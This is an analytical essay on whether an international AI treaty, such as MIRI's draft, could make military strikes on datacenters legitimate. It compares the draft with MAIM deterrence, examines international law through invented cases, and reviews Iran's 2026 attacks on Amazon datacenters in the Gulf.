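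The draft agreement provides for the use of force, whereas most arms treaties leave it out of the text and let governments draw their own conclusions. Its drafters included force because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, and because written rules may restrain governments that would attack anyway. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, presents it as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. This describes relations among the members fairly well, but a country outside the coalition that wanted to train its own AI might be less convinced that the coalition is defensive.

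### Deterrence without a treaty

Eight months before the MIRI draft appeared, three Americans proposed restraining AI projects by threats alone: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

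Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state racing for superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of the system, and may become strong enough to dominate everyone else if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, starting with secret operations that spoil training runs and going as far as physical attacks on datacenters. If each great power knows that the others will do this, none will dare to race for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and that no treaty is needed to create it.

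The aim is also much narrower than MIRI's. States would keep developing AI and competing for economic and military advantage, as long as none of them tried to gain dominance. Terrorists and other rogue actors would face separate controls on chips and on the weights of powerful models.

| | Yudkowsky, 2023 | MIRI draft, 2025 | MAIM, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common agreement | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
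| What it is meant to stop | Large training runs anywhere | Work towards superintelligence anywhere | A rival's bid for AI dominance |
| Who may attack | The allied countries | Any member | Any rival that is able to |
| Openness | Warnings in advance | Public statement at the time or soon after | Warnings in advance, but sabotage may be secret |

Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement only "potentially stable". To keep it stable, they want governments to agree on clear steps of escalation, be more open with one another about their datacenters, and build them far from cities. Building them there would save lives in an attack, but it would also make attacking more tempting.

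Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper came out. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, based on its own judgment that a rival's project has become too dangerous. That judgment could be wrong because a datacenter training a dominant AI may look much like one training a better chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count setting escalation thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked problems" that no technical fix will solve.

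A country that fears sabotage can also spread its chips over many sites, bury them or put them under military guard. Its rival then has less time to act and needs more violent means. A government that has lost a datacenter to a missile may retaliate against other kinds of targets. MIRI argues that without any agreement, frightened states may attack one another's AI projects anyway, so it is safer to give them inspections, a procedure for disputes and an agreed way out first.

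The legal case for MAIM is weak too. The UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as force, so a standing threat to bomb a rival's datacenters may be unlawful even if it is never carried out. Quietly slowing down a training run might not count as force, but destroying a datacenter would. The attacker would then have to claim self-defence against a country that had not attacked it and might have no plan to. MIRI's draft has the same problem with non-members, but its members at least consent in advance to Protective Actions, while no country gives such consent under MAIM.

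Fear of losing power would also be part of the motive. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a rival's successful, fully controlled AI as a reason for sabotage, because of what the rival could do with it. Walzer rejected this kind of argument, which European governments had used to justify wars for the balance of power. Supporters can answer that superintelligence might give one state permanent control over all the others, which no eighteenth-century king could have hoped for.

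### Support from governments in late 2026

No government is known to have endorsed the MIRI draft or agreed that others may destroy datacenters on its territory. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They still said that the political will did not exist in the version published in 2026 conference proceedings.

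Politicians have shown some interest in the broader problem. A reporter raised Yudkowsky's article at a White House press briefing within days of its publication, and MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book, mentions that members of both houses of Congress have asked which laws would help. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. But asking which laws would help does not commit a member of Congress to a treaty, and the people who signed the statement were not endorsing airstrikes by doing so.

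MIRI argued in May 2026 that political will often looks absent until it suddenly appears, for instance after an alarming accident. In the meantime, it suggests smaller steps. The United States and China could begin by jointly promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and tracking the chips in their own countries. They could then warn each other of major training runs and test ways of checking compliance with limits, before negotiating a ban and inviting other countries to join. The two governments could take the first steps without deciding anything about the use of force.

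## Whether a treaty would make a datacenter strike legitimate

Suppose that governments one day signed an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, and that a member then openly bombed a datacenter under it. The argument that the strike would be rightful has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The forbidden training could kill people everywhere.
2. Waiting may remove the last chance to stop it.
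3. Inspectors can establish that someone has broken the rule.
4. Many states agreed to the rule beforehand.
5. A declared strike under the agreement is therefore rightful, although the same strike by one state acting alone would not be.

Israel made similar claims about danger and delay in 1981, and other governments still condemned the Osirak raid. The argument that a datacenter strike would be legitimate therefore has to rest mostly on what the agreement adds, which is inspectors and prior consent.

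### Is every forbidden training run dangerous?

The agreement forbids all training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A superintelligence might kill everyone, but most runs slightly over that limit would probably be harmless. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. They say they would rather set limits by what a finished system can do, but that nobody can reliably predict this before training it.

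That is a good reason for a low limit but a much weaker reason for bombing every datacenter that exceeds it, because a limit can be sensible even if breaking it does not justify a violent response.

A government that trains a forbidden AI may have no wish to hurt anyone, and its own members would die with everyone else if its critics are right. Such a disaster would be an accident, which is hard to describe as an armed attack, so the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter fits this danger badly. Necessity, the plea that a state had to break a rule to prevent a grave and imminent peril, fits it better.

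In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, and Britain openly bombed the wreck to burn its oil. No government protested. The case offers little legal support for bombing a building inside another country, because the target was a wreck on the high seas and Britain had tried other methods first. The International Law Commission's rules also exclude necessity as an excuse for breaking a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggressive force.

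### How long can the members wait?

A datacenter with 50,000 H100 chips, working at half its maximum speed, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours. Under the draft, a suspected member has 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint, so the breach could be over before the member responded.

But a run a hundred times larger would take the same datacenter about 47 days, and one a thousand times larger would take more than a year. If the danger grows mainly with the scale of training, the treaty's members would usually have weeks for warnings, sanctions and a request to the Security Council. A secret improvement in training methods could shorten that time. This possibility is the best argument for acting early, but a government could make that argument about almost any datacenter at any time.

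The last chance to stop an AI is in one way more final than the last chance to stop a reactor, because a finished model is a file that its owner can copy to another site. Bombing the datacenter a day after training ends might therefore achieve nothing.

The members would still have to show that nothing less than bombing would work. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who points out that disabling some of the cooling units can take a datacenter offline. Cutting its power might do the same. Either would probably kill fewer people than destroying the building, although a determined government could repair the damage and continue.

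### Proof of a forbidden training run

Outsiders can judge a reactor more easily than a datacenter.

| | Reactor | Datacenter |
|---|---|---|
| Finding it | Large and slow to build | Easy with 100,000 H100s, uncertain with 1,000, quite difficult below 100 |
| What outsiders can observe | A specialised building and its fuel supply | Power use and heat, which give only clues about the work inside |
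| Trace of the offence | Nuclear material that inspectors can weigh and sample | A file that its owner can copy, move or delete |
| Ordinary uses | Electricity, research and medical isotopes | Banking, payments, medical records and running existing AI models |

Inspectors could probably detect forbidden training at a datacenter that a member had declared. Scher and colleagues suggest using cameras, measuring power use and rerunning some of the declared work to verify it. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow cables that would let a company run its chatbot but not train a new one. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

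They would have much more trouble with a secret site. The draft allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, and the inspected government must approve the inspectors. A country that never joined might have no inspectors.

RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes a similar problem in war. Armies cannot reliably tell whether an enemy is using a commercial datacenter, because cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients and can move work between sites, which may be in different countries. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that a state trying to cut off its enemy's computing might attack datacenters in neutral countries. Members of an AI agreement could be tempted to do the same if a company in one country trained a forbidden model on chips in another.

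The best reply is that people are harder to hide than files. Scher and colleagues cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a very large budget to build a leading model. Intelligence agencies might notice if several of them disappeared into a government project. The draft treaty also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. One well-placed engineer could provide better evidence than satellite images, but a government that published the engineer's account might expose its source. If it released only a summary, other governments would have to trust it, as many were asked to do before the invasion of Iraq.

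Proof would also be difficult after a strike. At Al-Kibar, IAEA inspectors found uranium particles the year after Israel destroyed the building. Burnt servers may reveal much less about which programs they were running. If inspectors found no proof, the attacker could say that the fire had destroyed it, and it might be impossible to tell whether that was true.

The accused government would probably say that it was using a peaceful technology. Resolution 487 recognised every state's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar promise. Under the AI draft, members could keep using their chips under supervision but would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Non-members would also need the coalition's permission to buy other advanced chips, including the kind in ordinary phones. Scher and colleagues present access to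 AI chips as an incentive to join, but a non-member might reasonably see the restrictions as punishment for refusing to sign.

### What prior agreement can change

A prior treaty would make a strike more legitimate in at least two ways. It would give fair warning, and it would require the attackers to accept the same limits on their own AI training. Israel could not claim to accept the same limits when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, because it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not allow inspectors into Dimona.

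The number of states that have signed a treaty does not change the rights of a state that has not. Even members might have consented to less than it seems. Under Article XIV of the draft, amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, so the United States and China could initially rewrite the terms for everyone else. The head of the technical body could also immediately lower the training limit for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. A member might therefore face an attack for training that was lawful when it signed. Supporters can answer that rules on a fast-moving technology must change quickly, and that an unhappy member can leave. But leaving takes a year and requires the member to give up its large clusters.

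The High-level Panel objected to unilateral prevention in 2004 because allowing one state to do it would mean allowing every state to. A common rule partly meets this objection because the members would apply the same limits. But Article XII would let any member decide to attack, so the agreement would give many governments the power to strike first.

A strike could also violate the laws of war, however many states signed the treaty. These laws apply once one state attacks another, and they protect civilian buildings even when the attacker had good reason to use force. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A datacenter where a company trains a chatbot larger than the treaty allows probably meets neither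 condition.

Supporters could reply that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon ever made. That argument might hold for an army's secret AI project. It is less convincing for a commercial one, because a target's contribution to military action has to be more than speculative. It also fits poorly with the main fear behind the agreement, that someone will build a superintelligence by mistake.

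### Three invented cases

In all three cases, the agreement resembles MIRI's draft and has 120 members, led by the United States and China.

Marovia joined the treaty in 2029 and declared two datacenters with a total of 4,000 H100s. In May 2033 a new government expels the inspectors and disconnects the cameras, but does not give notice that it is leaving the treaty. Satellites show that both buildings are still using a lot of power. Marovia has clearly broken its duty to accept inspection. That alone would not permit an attack under Article XII, which requires credible evidence of forbidden AI work, and the chips could be running old models. If another member bombed the datacenters anyway, its legal case would depend on whether Marovia's 2029 consent still counted after being withdrawn in practice. Lawyers disagree about this, so the members would be much safer with a Security Council decision.

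Marovia's allies and many governments that distrust foreign intervention would object to a strike. The Non-Aligned Movement condemned the bombing of Al-Kibar even though Syria had hidden a reactor from inspectors. But the treaty would greatly strengthen the members' case, because they would know how many chips Marovia had and when inspectors last saw them, and Marovia could not claim ignorance of the rules. If the members also had good evidence of training, many governments would probably accept a limited strike more readily than they accepted the Osirak raid.

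Tellen, a country of three million people, never joined the agreement. It bought 2,000 H100s before the agreement took effect, and a university uses them to train a model in the national language. The training run will pass the agreement's limit in about 12 days. The building that houses the chips also holds hospital records and the country's payment system. The agreement's members warn Tellen twice and then bomb the building without going to the Security Council.

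This attack is illegal because Tellen has attacked nobody and consented to nothing, and the Council has made no decision against it. Most non-members would object, because they could be attacked next. Many members would keep quiet, but they had promised in advance not to treat such strikes as aggression, so their silence would be weak evidence that they thought this one was rightful. The treaty gave the members no right to bomb Tellen, although it did give Tellen a warning and an invitation to join, which is fairer than a surprise attack.

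The treaty's members would also have a poor excuse for not asking the Security Council. The United States and China already agree, so only Britain, France and Russia could veto a resolution. If the treaty's members could not persuade nine Council members that a university in a small country endangered the world, their evidence would probably be weak.

In the hardest case, Russia never joined the treaty and is building a datacenter with 100,000 H100s. An attack would be as illegal as the one on Tellen, and Russia could veto any Security Council resolution to authorise it. The law would be the same for Britain or France, although different states would support each of them. Russia's allies and most neutral states would object, and so might treaty members that did not want to risk a nuclear war over one datacenter.

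Here the treaty would help most before any attack, by organising a shared embargo on chips and making the members' warning more credible. It would do little to justify the attack itself. Supporters could argue that some people would survive a nuclear war but nobody would survive a hostile superintelligence. That argument, if sound, would equally justify an attack by a single state acting alone. The members would also find it hard to meet the High-level Panel's requirement that force be unlikely to do more harm than inaction, unless they had strong evidence that this particular datacenter was about to produce something catastrophic.

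### Would powerful members accept strikes on their own sites?

If the members bombed Tellen but negotiated with Russia, small countries would conclude that enforcement depended more on a country's military strength than on how dangerous its datacenter was. The members could answer that attacking Russia might start a nuclear war, which is a good reason to treat the two countries differently. But other governments would also learn from the different treatment that nuclear weapons are the best protection for a datacenter.

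The same problem would exist inside the agreement. Under the draft, China could bomb a datacenter in Virginia if it had credible evidence of a forbidden run, and the United States would have promised not to retaliate if the attack met the draft's conditions. It is very hard to imagine an American president keeping that promise, or a Chinese leader keeping it after an attack near Shanghai. Other members would probably assume that both countries would break the promise, even if neither said so in advance.

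Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China other privileges. The two countries' inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs everywhere in the coalition, and the technical body would have to pass all its information to both governments. Sensitive sites, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, could be monitored less closely, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might damage the agreement if other countries thought it unfair. American and Chinese companies could also keep the powerful models they had already trained, while a company in Brazil or India could not train a new one to compete.

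Unequal treaties can attract members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, although it allows only five of them to have nuclear weapons. The AI draft is fairer in one respect, since its training limits apply to everyone. But governments that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not have to agree that others could bomb them, so its wide membership is weak evidence that governments would accept Article XII.

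The two leading powers could make equal enforcement more believable by first making their own datacenters vulnerable. Scher and colleagues mention that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large clusters, allowing either government to shut the other's down permanently. The two governments could also move important clusters to third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. These measures are not in the draft's main text, and both governments would have reason to refuse them, partly because a hacker who found the switches could do enormous damage. But if Washington and Beijing accepted them, a small country would have much better reason to believe that the rules applied to everyone, and the members would have less need to bomb datacenters.

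### The attacks on Gulf datacenters

Iran has already attacked commercial datacenters, though not to enforce an AI agreement. On 1 March 2026, its drones hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, probably by a nearby strike. UNIDIR calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial datacenters.

Iranian media said that the Revolutionary Guards wanted to identify the datacenters' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security objects that an army must establish that role before it attacks. The US military does use Amazon's cloud services, but there is no public evidence that it used these sites. The Guards gave a different reason in April, when they claimed another strike on Amazon in Bahrain. According to Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain*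 (2026), they described it as retaliation for assassinations and called the companies they were targeting "espionage" firms. Euronews (2026) reported that in July they claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles.

The Gulf governments treated the attacks as part of Iran's wider aggression. Bahrain's interior ministry used the word "aggression" about a fire at a company's premises, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The Emirati government called Iran's missile and drone attacks "unprovoked" in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Welcomes UN Security Council Adoption of Resolution Condemning Iran’s Attacks* (2026). The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)* deplored attacks on "critical civilian infrastructure" but did not name datacenters. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a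 "blatant misuse" of the Council, according to The Times of Israel's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026).

These reactions are weak evidence of how governments would react to a strike under an AI agreement. Iran was already at war, and it was firing at airports and energy plants too. It did not claim that Amazon was training a dangerous AI, and it had no treaty to cite. Governments that condemned the whole campaign did not have to decide whether a datacenter could ever be a proper target. Lawyers did discuss that question, but mostly under the rules for fighting a war. Just Security explicitly set aside whether Iran was entitled to use force against the Emirates and Bahrain at all, which would be the first question about a peacetime strike.

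The attacks do provide some evidence about unequal treatment. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two datacenters in Tehran on 5 March in response to the Iranian attacks. One reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards, which might have made it a lawful target. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) concludes that the Iranian attacks were likely war crimes but that there was too little information to judge the strikes on Tehran. Six days after the Tehran strikes, the Security Council condemned Iran without mentioning them. The American veto would also protect the United States if it bombed a datacenter under an AI agreement.

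The damage in the Gulf is better evidence of what such a strike could do to civilians. The March attacks disrupted banking, payments and delivery services across the region. In September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Scher and colleagues thought governments could probably shut down datacenters without much harm to their surroundings. That may be true of a building full of AI chips, and the draft asks members to keep such chips apart from other computers where they can. A country that never joined would have no duty to separate them, and it might put its AI chips next to servers holding hospital records to discourage an attack.
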